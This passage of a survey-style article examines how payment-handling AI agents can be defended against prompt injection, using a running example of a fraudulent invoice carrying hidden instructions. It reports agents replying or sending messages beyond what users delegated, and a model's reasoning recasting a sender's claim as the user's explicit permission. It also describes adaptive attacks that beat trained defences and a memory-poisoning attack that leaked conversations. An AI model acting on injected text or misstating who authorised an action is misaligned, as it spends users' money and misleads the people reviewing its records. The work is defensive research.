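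The owner could avoid this choice by approving every payment. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, requires approval for each purchase. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) argues that this cannot last, because an agent that always needs approval is just "a faster checkout button". She imagines an agent that plans a family holiday within a $5,000 budget but books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend. Every payment is authorised, but the trip is not what the user asked for. Wagman wants mandates to record the user's priorities, the trade-offs they would accept and the decisions the agent must bring back to them.

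A program can easily enforce a rule such as "nothing non-refundable without asking me" if the merchant labels which fares are refundable. Checking whether a hotel suits small children takes judgement, and a second language model used for that check could be misled too.

A sensible compromise for the firm is to let the agent pay verified accounts automatically and ask the owner about all others. AP2 already lets a company that cannot confirm a limit send the purchase back for the user's direct approval. A firm that pays the same ten suppliers every month would get few requests, but one that hires new tradespeople every week would get many, and its owner might start to approve them without checking.

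### Certificates of validity

In AP2, the bank or merchant checks the limits itself. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that the agent instead attach a mathematical proof that its action satisfies a formal rule.

The method turns the rule into an arithmetic expression that is 0 if the action satisfies the rule and positive if it does not. A requirement that t equals u becomes (t − u)², which is 0 only when they are equal. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is 0 only if all of them are. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is 0 if any factor is.

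Suppose the firm has two verified accounts, which we can number 11 and 14 for simplicity. The rule is that the amount must be below £1,000 and the account, a, must be 11 or 14. This becomes

r + (a − 11)² × (a − 14)²

where r is 0 if the amount is below the limit and 1 otherwise. Paying £940 to account 14 gives 0. If the fraudster's account is number 17, the result is 0 + 36 × 9 = 324, so the agent cannot produce a valid proof, apart from a tiny chance of error in the cryptography.

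The firm sets the rule, and a compiler translates it into equations. The agent, or a program working with it, produces a short proof that the equations hold. The bank checks the proof and rejects the payment if the check fails. The certificate contains the proof, the proposed action and any public data needed for the check. It also identifies the rule, the compiler version and the proof system's settings.

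The proof would let the bank confirm that an account was on the firm's supplier list without trusting the agent or seeing the list. The public data would have to include a hash of the real list, or else the agent could prove that the account was on a list it had made up. For a rule as simple as the firm's, it would be easier to give the bank the account numbers. Certificates are more useful when the data is confidential or the calculation is too long for the bank to repeat.

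A certificate proves only that the action satisfies the rule as someone wrote it. If the firm's rule mentions only the amount, the formula becomes just r, and the £940 payment to the fraudster gets a valid certificate. Gabbay calls this the specification gap and says mathematics alone cannot close it. The proposal is also at an early stage. Gabbay gives the core translation and some small examples, and leaves a working system and measurements of its overhead to later work.

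### Signed prompts

The owner or developer can also sign the file that holds the agent's standing instructions. The software verifies the signature before it sends the instructions to the model. If an intruder deletes the line "pay only verified accounts" from the file, the check fails and the agent does not start. This is useful because a change to that file would affect everything the agent did afterwards.

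Injected text invalidates the signature only if it changes the signed file, though some vendors make the broader claim without this qualification. In the invoice example, let P be the signed instructions, σ their signature and D the text of the invoice. The software confirms that Verify(P, σ) = 1 when the agent starts. When the agent later opens the invoice, the software sends the model P followed by D. The fraudster's hidden text is in D, so P and σ have not changed, and repeating the check would still return 1.

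Extending the signature to D does not solve the problem, because someone has to sign D. The owner cannot sign an invoice before it arrives. The agent's software could sign everything it sends to the model, but it would sign the hidden text too. Suppliers could sign their invoices, which would expose imitations but not false invoices from a dishonest supplier.

A valid signature also does not give the owner's instructions more weight than the text of the invoice, because the model still receives both in one stream of tokens.

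### Evidence that crosses company boundaries

Delegation records are most useful when every company involved in a payment can connect them to its own records. Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, discusses this in Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money. Can anyone prove you authorised it?* (2026). In the article's example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

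Luitel lists five requirements for evidence that would settle such a dispute:

1. A verifiable link between the user's account, the particular agent and the task.
2. Limits specific to that task.
3. A verifiable link between the different companies' records of the transaction.
4. A check before each action.
5. Records that reveal any later alteration.

To meet the third requirement, Luitel suggests attaching a random task reference to every request, which each company would keep in its records. The reference gives the agent no authority by itself, and it should be short-lived, because companies could otherwise use it to track a person's activity. The provider would also keep the user's original words next to the formal limits that the user approved. If the agent had turned "do not buy it" into a limit of $30, an investigator could see the mistake.

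AP2 meets some of these requirements, but its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves open how long companies must keep the evidence and how anyone would retrieve it later. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft paper on agent identity. Its proposed first project covers the easier case of agents working inside an organisation and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

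The five requirements would have prevented the shirt purchase, because the agent broke a limit that the retailer could have checked. They would not have prevented the invoice fraud under the broad mandate. The records would have connected the owner, the agent, the task and the payment, and the bank would have checked the only limit there was. The requirements do not include recording where the account number came from.

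### How widely agents sign

The latest AI Agent Index lists only ChatGPT Agent as signing its requests as of 31 December 2025. According to the index's *Further Details*, the researchers used public information and did not test the agents. They could have missed signing that a company had not documented.

Signing has spread since then, mainly through Web Bot Auth, a method that lets automated software sign its requests to websites. Meunier and Major (2026), of Cloudflare and Google, describe it in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft internet standard from September. According to the security company CHEQ, Shopify announced in May 2026 that it signs requests from its bots and agents, and Google began signing requests from its bots and crawlers in June. Lumar reports in its *Web Bot Auth directory* that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs requests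 by default, but that the method is still niche on the open web.

These signatures let a website identify the company whose software is visiting it. They don't show what the user asked for or what limits the user set, so they provide much less than a delegation record would. Mandates are at an earlier stage. AP2's published sample agents use simulated payment companies, and the FIDO Alliance's working groups are still writing the standards.

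## Can a model learn to tell whose instruction it is reading?

Signatures and mandates do not change the model, so it can still act on an outsider's text as if the owner had written it. Since 2024 researchers have tried to train models to recognise where text comes from. If this worked perfectly, the firm's agent would recognise the hidden text in the false invoice as an outsider's and not act on it.

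### Training a model to rank its sources

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives a language model one channel for the developer's instruction and another for data. The paper explains this design by comparison with early telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices. People discovered that a toy whistle from a cereal box could imitate a signal and get them free calls, and phone companies fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel.

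StruQ combines a front end with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The front end puts a reserved separator between the instruction and the data, and removes anything in the data that could pass for a separator. In some of the fine-tuning examples, the data contains an extra instruction, and the model learns to ignore it. On two open models, the success rate of every hand-written attack fell below 2%. An automated attack that used the model's internal calculations still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama, down from 97%.

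An agent sometimes needs to follow an outsider's instruction, such as a supplier's request to quote a reference number, so it can't ignore every instruction in the data as a program that only summarises text can. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to allow for this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They ranked the developer's system message highest, then the user's messages, then the model's own output, and finally the results of tools. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones and ignore one that conflicts with them.

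The researchers made training examples for both cases. For instructions that fit, they split up a request such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" and placed the pieces at different ranks. The model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For instructions that conflict, it learned to answer as if it had not seen them. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness improved by up to 63% on the main tests, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks.

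Wallace and colleagues assumed, for simplicity, that every instruction in a web page or tool result conflicts with the user's. A model trained this way should also ignore the supplier's reference number. They left this for later work and wrote that their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

OpenAI deployed the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini, and other researchers have since refined the idea. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, uses five levels and treats violations near the top as more severe. These methods all rely on software outside the model to label the text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training makes labeling errors more dangerous, because the model gives more weight to whatever appears under a privileged label.

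Training a model to ignore instructions also does little about false statements, such as a fraudster's account number printed in the usual place on an invoice.

### Building the source into the model's calculations

In StruQ and the instruction hierarchy, markers in the text show its source, and the model learns from examples how much weight to give them. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) changes the model's calculations as well, in a design called a provenance-aware transformer. A transformer is the standard type of language model.

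Before the model runs, the application gives every token one of four labels, called rings. The source of each piece of text is already available to the application, so it can assign the labels without judging what the text says.

| Ring | Source | Example in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operator's system prompt | Standing instructions from the agent's provider |
| 1 | The model's own earlier output | The agent's notes and tool calls |
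| 2 | The user, and other content the application permits | The owner's request |
| 3 | Untrusted outside sources | The emailed invoice |

The labels enter the calculation in two places. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the design adds a second list that depends on the ring:

x_i = E_tok[t_i] + α · E_org[r_i]

Here t_i is the token, r_i is its ring, and E_tok and E_org are tables of these lists. The number α sets how strongly the ring contributes. Training adjusts α so that the label's effect isn't lost in later steps.

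The second place is attention, the step that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. An ordinary transformer calculates a score for each pair of tokens from their content alone. The new design adds a term for their rings:

a_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_k + B[r_i, r_j]

The lists q_i and k_j come from tokens i and j, and d_k is their length. B is a four-by-four table. At the start of the second training stage, every entry is zero except two, which have a large negative value, −δ. One applies when the model's own tokens attend to ring 3 tokens, and the other when ring 2 tokens do. The second entry keeps untrusted text from affecting how the model represents the user's words and, through them, its answer.

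The model turns scores into weights with an exponential function. Adding −δ to an untrusted token's score therefore multiplies its weight by e^(−δ), before the model rescales the weights to add up to 1. If δ were 5, the multiplier would be about 0.007. The untrusted text's influence becomes very small but does not reach zero.

Training has two stages. The first uses 105,000 ordinary examples with ring labels, including conversations, exam questions, mathematics and code. Two extra penalties push the lists for rings 0 and 2 in different directions and make the ring 0 list larger. The second stage uses 60,200 examples, 24,079 of which contain an injected instruction, and trains the model to answer as if that instruction were absent. Skipping the first stage hardly changed the model's resistance to attack but made it less useful in general. A judge preferred its answers to the original model's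 only 18–29% of the time, compared with 43–61% after both stages.

Zhang, Huang and Gu tested four open models of 360 million to 8 billion parameters. They compared their design with the undefended models, with published defences based on prompting, detection and fine-tuning, and with models that had similar fine-tuning but no ring components. On test cases similar to the training data, attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against both the full design and fine-tuning alone. The rings helped more on unfamiliar cases. In one set of these, attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded 43.6% of the time with no defence, 17.8% with fine-tuning alone and 0.03% with the rings.

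They also ran white-box adaptive attacks, in which the attacker can see the model's weights and calculations. Two existing automated methods each had 2,000 steps to find text that would defeat LLaMA-3-8B.

| Attack method | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Full ring design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 50.71% | 3.19% | 1.44% |
| NeuExe | 48.44% | 19.69% | 1.56% |

(The paper's text gives 0.87% for the last figure.) No choice of words can change a token's ring, which is how Zhang, Huang and Gu explain the low rates. But an attacker doesn't need to change the ring if ring 3 text keeps a little influence.

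A bigger doubt concerns how they labelled the examples. In the second training stage, they inserted each injected instruction into a document from ring 2 and put only the inserted words in ring 3. They built the test set of familiar cases the same way. The labels therefore marked exactly which words were the attack, but an application that receives an invoice doesn't have that information. It would have to put the whole invoice in ring 3, and the model would then suppress the amount due along with the hidden text.

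Zhang, Huang and Gu acknowledge that the design suppresses legitimate ring 3 content just as strongly. They suggest using more rings, or weaker suppression combined with a detector. They tested usefulness on 805 general requests, which is weak evidence of how well the model can work from an untrusted document, and that is most of what an invoice agent does. If the agent does manage to read the account number and copies it into its notes, the copy enters ring 1, so code outside the model has to keep it labelled as untrusted.

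### Injection scores in recent system cards

Developers of the largest models publish injection results in their system cards. The table gives figures from two of Anthropic's cards, as VentureBeat and Digital Applied (2026) report them.

| Model | Card | Setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Restricted coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
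| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

The results depend heavily on the setting. Paying bills by clicking through a bank's website is more like the graphical tests than the coding ones, so 0.41% is little reassurance to a firm choosing an agent for that job.

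An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would be more than 99% likely to succeed within 25 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200. This suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost always fail in others, so a developer has to test repeated attempts rather than calculate their success rate from the single-attempt rate.

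OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol had 97.13% robustness against indirect injections, which arrive in outside material, according to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). The figure for direct injections was 99.99%. If robustness means the share of attacks that fail, about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. OpenAI and Anthropic use different tests, so we can't use these figures to rank GPT-6 Sol against Claude. Both companies announced newer models in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026; OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026).

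### Why training may never be enough

The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked in 2025 included StruQ and Meta SecAlign, another model trained to resist injections. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's static attacks, and an adaptive search raised it to 96%. The adaptive attack succeeded against StruQ in every case the researchers tried. Most of the successful attacks on the trained defences made the model misjudge where the text came from, which the training was meant to prevent. Chawin Sitawarin worked on both StruQ and the 2025 study.

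Nasr and colleagues think the problem is training on a fixed set of attacks. They note that in image recognition, this kind of training failed against new attacks, and the only version that gave meaningful protection generated new attacks against the model throughout training. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants in a public competition collectively succeeded on all of them.

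This study shows why two existing attack methods are a limited test. It came before the ring design, so it does not show that the design would fail. Nasr and colleagues want people to build attacks for the particular defence, and they want human attackers involved.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) make a more basic objection in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. They argue that separating instructions from data is the wrong goal for autonomous agents, because whether an agent should act on a piece of text depends on the context. They draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, its subject, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may be shared. They apply the same questions to an agent's actions. For example, an email saying that the department head has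 approved a refund contains no instruction, but the agent should act on it if the approval is real and the user has delegated such decisions. Otherwise, it should not.

To test this, they wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause, which in one version claimed that the recipient's assistant already had permission to reply. Two commercial-style detectors that saw only the emails could barely tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where guessing would score 0.5.

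They then gave the emails to two agents whose user had asked only for a summary, so neither should have replied. The agent using an ordinary Llama model replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed permission and 49.8% of the neutral ones. The agent using SecAlign, a version of the same model trained against injections, replied to 88.2% and 85.1%. In this test, training against familiar injections did not teach the model to stay within what the user had delegated, and may have made it worse at doing so.

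An automated attacker that could revise its emails over several rounds did better than the fixed emails. It got an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reply without permission in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The agent's standing instructions made this easier by telling it to act on its own judgement without checking with the user first.

### Two invoices that look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also give a short proof that some errors are unavoidable. Suppose there are two possible situations, and the agent has exactly the same information in both. In one the action is appropriate, and in the other an attacker has produced the same appearance. Let p be the probability that the agent acts on this information. It then carries out the attack with probability p and wrongly blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − p. The two always add up to 1:

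p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the error rates is therefore 50% or more.

In the invoice case, a real supplier's invoice with a new account number can look just like a fraudster's. If the agent pays such invoices 10% of the time, it pays a tenth of the fraudulent ones and refuses nine-tenths of the genuine ones. Recognizing sources better would not help, because both invoices arrive by email from outside and would get the same ring. A human bookkeeper with only the invoice couldn't tell them apart either.

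The proof is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It applies only if two such situations exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say it doesn't show that every deployment has them. A check against outside information, such as a phone call to the supplier, can remove the problem.

### What training is still good for

Defenders can reasonably answer that most fraudsters lack a research team's resources. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for some defences, feedback such as a detector's confidence score, which a stranger emailing invoices would not get. They also credit detectors with stopping some unsophisticated attacks. But a fraudster can practise on one model and then attack another. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took the best emails written against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and sent them unchanged to agents running three other models, the emails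 worked between 63.3% and 92.6% of the time.

Clear instructions from the user also help. In 100 further scenarios with no deliberate attack, a colleague's email combined a task the user had authorised with an unapproved request to write to someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. An owner who tells the agent never to pay a new account without asking is likely to be safer than one who says "pay the invoices that come in", even if no code enforces the rule.

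None of the researchers who built these defences present training as sufficient. Wallace and colleagues expected it to work alongside safeguards such as asking users to approve actions, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian recommend combining better training with a separate system that checks claims against reliable records. For the microbusiness, a well-trained model should reduce the number of false invoices that get paid, but it would be unwise to make the model the only safeguard against paying them.

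### What a low failure rate means in a dispute

Suppose the owner says they never asked for the £940 payment, and the agent's provider replies that its model resists 99.6% of injections. We can't conclude from this that the owner probably did ask for it, because the provider's figure is the chance that an injection fails, and the dispute is about a payment that has already gone through.

Suppose agents at many firms read 10,000 invoices that contain injections. At a failure rate of 0.4%, the agents make 40 fraudulent payments. If ten owners also falsely deny payments they did request, there are 50 disputes, and the owner is telling the truth in 40 of them, or 80%. A better model would reduce the number of disputes, but identifying the honest owners would still require evidence about each disputed payment, which the model's test score doesn't provide.

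The ring labels would provide a little of this evidence if the application saved them. They would show that the account number was in text from outside the firm, but not who wrote that text, because ring 3 covers the real supplier, the fraudster and every other outsider.

The agent's own explanation may be misleading. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's written reasoning before and after one successful attack. At first the model recognised that the claim of permission came from the sender, but in the successful version it described the same permission as something the user had "explicitly stated". A sentence like that in an invoice agent's log would look like evidence against an owner who had given no such permission.

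## How can trust labels follow untrusted text through an agent?

The ring design loses track of untrusted text once the agent copies it into its own notes. Information-flow control avoids this by keeping the labels outside the model. Ordinary code labels each piece of data, computes the label of anything the agent makes from it, and checks the labels before each tool call. The hidden text in the false invoice may still mislead the model, but the code can refuse the payment because the account number came from outside.

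Labels record where text came from, and rules about tool calls limit what that text can change, so this approach doesn't need to recognise an injection by its wording. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an injection differs from a useful new instruction in where the text came from and how much it changes the task. For example, an agent summarising a bug report may find that the bug depends on a second report, and the user would probably welcome a summary of both.

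### Denning's lattice

Dorothy Denning developed the basic mathematics in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Most access controls at the time restricted who could open a file but not where its contents went next, so a program allowed to read a secret file could copy it into a public one.

Denning's model gives every piece of data a security class, or label. A flow relation, written A → B, means that data with label A may move to a place with label B. A combining operation, now usually called the join and written ⊔, gives the label of anything a program calculates from several inputs. If a program calculates z from x and y, then

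label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The join is the least restrictive label that both inputs may flow to. For instance, combining secret and top-secret data gives top-secret data. Labels don't have to be ranked in a single order. For example, a mixture of medical and financial records may go only to places cleared for both. A finite set of labels with a join for every pair and a lowest label is called a lattice.

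A program may put a value calculated from a₁, …, aₙ into b only if

label(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ) → label(b)

Denning also distinguished explicit flows, in which a program copies or calculates with data, from implicit ones. Suppose b is 1 and a program runs "if a = 0 then b := 0". Afterwards b shows whether a was 0, although the program never copied a into b. An agent has implicit flows too. If an invoice leads it to make one payment rather than another, the invoice has affected the outcome even if none of its text appears in the payment order.

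### Biba's integrity rule

Denning's examples mostly concern secrecy. K. J. Biba applied similar reasoning to trustworthiness in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. Biba considered a system to have integrity if it behaved as its creator intended, whether or not that behaviour was good.

The report separates direct threats, such as an intruder changing a protected file, from indirect ones, in which a system uses data that a malicious party has prepared. It compares a direct threat to a knife attack and an indirect one to poison in food. The false invoice is an indirect threat. Biba wrote that to stop indirect threats, a system must know the data's ultimate source and the path it took, every time the system uses that data.

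Rules for secrecy let data flow only to places at least as secret as the data. Biba's strict integrity policy runs the other way, and data may flow only to places that require no more trust than the data has. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, apply this rule to agents. If I stands for the level of trust, it amounts to

I(destination) ≤ I(source)

A stranger's invoice may therefore flow into a summary for the owner, but not into the account field of a payment.

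Many agent designs use just two integrity labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). Trusted data may go anywhere, so T → U holds, but U → T does not. The joins are:

- T ⊔ T = T
- T ⊔ U = U
- U ⊔ U = U

Data gets its first label at a source, such as the owner's request (trusted, T) or an incoming email (untrusted, U). When data is combined, the join combines the labels, and one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. The rules apply at sinks, the places where data has an effect, such as the payment tool. Since the join can never turn U back into T, a system also needs endorsement, a deliberate step that marks untrusted data as trusted after a check.

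### How FIDES tracks labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that applies these ideas to an agent's loop. The planner, a piece of ordinary code, keeps the conversation history and decides whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. In its simplest form the loop works like this:

1. The owner's request enters the history with the label T.
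2. The software sends the history to the model. The model's reply gets the join of the labels of everything the model received.
3. If the reply is a tool call, the software compares its labels with a policy and runs the tool only if the call passes.
4. The tool's result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any data the tool read.
5. The planner adds the result to the history. The history's new label is the join of its old label and the result's.

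An analyst can follow a variable from line to line in an ordinary program, but a language model calculates its reply from all the text together. Nobody has a precise way to trace which parts of the text affected the reply, so FIDES takes the cautious second step of assuming that all of them did.

With this simple loop, the history becomes untrusted as soon as the agent reads one email from outside, and every later tool call that requires a trusted decision fails. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results from the model. If a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the history's, the planner stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0`. The model can use the name in a later tool call, and the planner substitutes the contents just before the call. For example, the model can forward three emails to a colleague without reading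 them, so the history stays trusted.

Some tasks depend on what an email contains. For these, the model can request a variable's contents, which makes the history untrusted, or send a query to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The planner stores the quarantined model's answer in a new variable, still labelled untrusted.

The planner can also restrict the form of the answer, for example to yes or no, and the software that runs the quarantined model enforces the restriction. FIDES then adds the form to the label, so an untrusted yes-or-no answer is labeled (U, bool). A policy may let the main model read such an answer and still act, because the answer carries only one bit of information. For example, the main model first has the quarantined model check whether an email contains a meeting request. If the answer is yes, the main model has it put the details in another variable, then passes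 that variable unread to the calendar tool.

The restriction limits how much an attacker can communicate, but it doesn't make the answer true. If the question were "Is this account number genuine?", a fraudster's email could still cause the quarantined model to answer yes falsely, and that one bit would be enough for the fraud.

### Checking a tool call

FIDES gives a tool call one label for the decision to make it and a separate label for each argument. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), largely the same team writes the policy check as a condition on these labels. If ℓ is the decision's label, ℓᵢ is the label of argument i, and π is the label that the policy sets for each, the call may go ahead only if

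ℓ → π_f and ℓᵢ → πᵢ for every argument i

A messaging tool might require the label T (trusted) for the decision to send a message and for the choice of recipient, but accept U (untrusted) for the message's content. The agent could then send a colleague a summary of a web page without letting the page's author choose who receives it.

FIDES handles secrecy in the same way, with labels that list who may read each piece of data. If Ann and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carol may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. The email tool would not send the summary to anyone else.

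### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o and a static AgentDojo attack that names the agent's tools. The attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent. It succeeded 21 times against an agent with FIDES's variables but no policy checks, because the model could still open a variable and follow the instructions inside. It did not succeed when the policy checks were also on.

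With the checks on, FIDES had three failures under AgentDojo's scoring. The researchers examined these by hand and excluded them. Across the systems they tested, they excluded attempts the policy had blocked, actions the policy allowed, and attacks that altered some text without changing the agent's course of action or leaking secrets.

The zero doesn't show that FIDES would stop the invoice fraud, because the policies in these tests did not require a tool's arguments to be trusted. A wrong account number in an otherwise proper payment could have passed. Costa and colleagues mention that a stricter policy could also check arguments.

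The checks also reduced how much useful work the agents did. This table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

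With checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent on average, and 16 points more when both used OpenAI's o1. Banking was hard because in 44% of its tasks the agent had to see some data before it could tell what to do. Many of the tasks require it to read a file and follow the instructions inside, which the policy is meant to prevent.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that a fairer comparison would count how often each agent has to ask a person for approval. With o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action could complete only 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without asking for it. FIDES completed 50.1%, and their new agent, Prudentia, which shows the model the labels and rules so that it can plan around them, completed 59.1%. All these models are now old, and newer ones would probably use the variables better, as o1 did, but the check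 returns the same result whichever model is running.

### The invoice with two labels

Suppose the microbusiness's agent runs on FIDES, and the owner asks it to pay this week's invoices. The firm's policy requires a trusted decision to pay and a trusted account number, but allows an untrusted amount below £1,000 because the amount normally comes from the invoice.

| Step | Data | Label |
|---|---|---|
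| The owner makes the request | "Pay this week's invoices" | T |
| The agent opens the email | The invoice and its hidden text, in a variable | U |
| The quarantined model extracts the details | £940 and the fraudster's account number, in a second variable | U |
| The main model calls the payment tool | The decision to pay | T |
| The planner fills in the arguments | The account number | U |

The account number is labeled U, but the policy requires T, so the software blocks the payment. It would do so even if the hidden text had completely fooled the quarantined model. If the policy had applied only to the decision to pay, the money would have gone to the fraudster, because the owner did ask the agent to pay invoices.

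If a real supplier emailed an invoice with a new account number, the software would also label that number U and block the payment, because labels record where a number came from, not whether it is right.

The firm can fix this by keeping a register of verified supplier accounts. Before a payment, ordinary code compares the account number on the invoice with the one registered for that supplier. If they match, the code endorses the number by changing its label from U to T, and the payment goes through. If they don't, the agent asks the owner, who checks with the supplier and updates the register if the change is genuine.

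The lookup has to be an explicit exception to FIDES's normal rule, which would label the result untrusted because the supplier's name also came from the invoice. The exception is reasonable because the invoice can now only select an entry that the firm has already checked. If the firm has ten suppliers, a fraudster can influence which of them gets paid but cannot add an eleventh. The register is itself a sink, so only trusted data should be able to change it.

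Endorsing too much at once is dangerous. Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a whole variable, such as an email containing ten tasks, where Kolluri and colleagues note that one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But if the owner endorsed the false invoice after looking at it on screen, the hidden text would become trusted along with the visible text. Kolluri and colleagues assume in their tests that a person would catch malicious actions, and they leave the design of the approval screen to future work. The firm would be safer endorsing just the account number.

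### Label explosion

Without endorsement, labels become steadily more restrictive as an agent works. An assistant that runs all day will eventually mix something untrusted into almost all the information it holds. Security researchers call this label explosion or label creep, and have proposed several remedies.

One approach is to divide the work among several agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates teams of agents carrying out tasks of 20 tool calls and measures the share of calls that introduced a restrictive label or took place under one. In the simulation, each agent kept every label it encountered, and nothing could relax a label.

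The arrangement of the team made some difference. A central coordinator that handles all messages collects every agent's labels and spreads them. In teams of five with four sensitive calls per task, this raised the share by about 5 percentage points compared with an ideal arrangement of direct connections. Keeping sensitive tools with particular agents helped, as did adding agents, although the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the team's size. No arrangement stopped the spread completely. Even if the firm had one agent read email and another make payments, the second would still need the amount from the invoice. The simulation used no language models, so it measures how labels spread, not how many tasks a real team would finish.

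Finer labels can also help. FIDES can label each field of an email separately. The sender's address might be trusted because mail servers can authenticate it, while the subject and body remain untrusted. The agent could then sort invoices by sender without affecting the history's label. But an authenticated address shows only where a message came from, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns against automatically trusting the message's contents. Free text is harder to divide than an email because nothing in a stream of tokens marks which words should share a label. The paper suggests using existing boundaries, such as separate messages or the website that supplied the text.

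Permissive propagation is meant to ignore inputs that didn't influence a reply. In a method that Costa and colleagues describe, software estimates which messages influenced a reply, and the model then writes a new reply from those messages alone. The new reply takes only their labels. Suppose the agent has read forty emails, none relevant to the rent, when the owner asks it to pay the rent to an account in the register. The agent could make that payment with a trusted label. The method wouldn't release the payment for the false invoice, because that account number came from the email.

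*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes soft labels as a direction for research. These would replace "trusted" and "untrusted" with an estimate of how much information an output carries about each source. A safe limit would be hard to choose because an eight-digit account number can carry almost 27 bits and a yes-or-no answer only one, but either could be enough to misdirect a payment. The firm would still need a rule about which data may supply the account number.

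### Memory across sessions

An agent with memory can act on untrusted text days after reading it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which an instruction in an untrusted document or website got into the saved memories of ChatGPT's macOS app. The app then sent all the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

FIDES discards its labels at the end of each run, as *MemLineage* (2026) points out. If the agent saved the fraudster's account number on Monday, it could treat the number as its own note on Tuesday. *MemLineage* attaches the label to the memory entry, so the label survives from one session to the next, and suggests running FIDES on top.

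Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, combines lasting labels with a fixed plan. In their example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from a company called Acme and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user says, "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday".

SPA stores the invoice's contents, its label and a short description separately. When the model plans Tuesday's payment, it sees only the description. It must write the whole plan in one attempt, before any tool runs. Ordinary code then works through the plan and calculates the label at every step. When the plan retrieves the invoice, the code restores Monday's label, so the account number is still untrusted. If the payment tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects the plan before anything happens.

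SPA also tracks implicit flows within the plan. It keeps a label, pc, for the conditions under which each step runs. When the plan reaches a condition c, the label for the steps that depend on it becomes

pc′ = pc ⊔ label(c)

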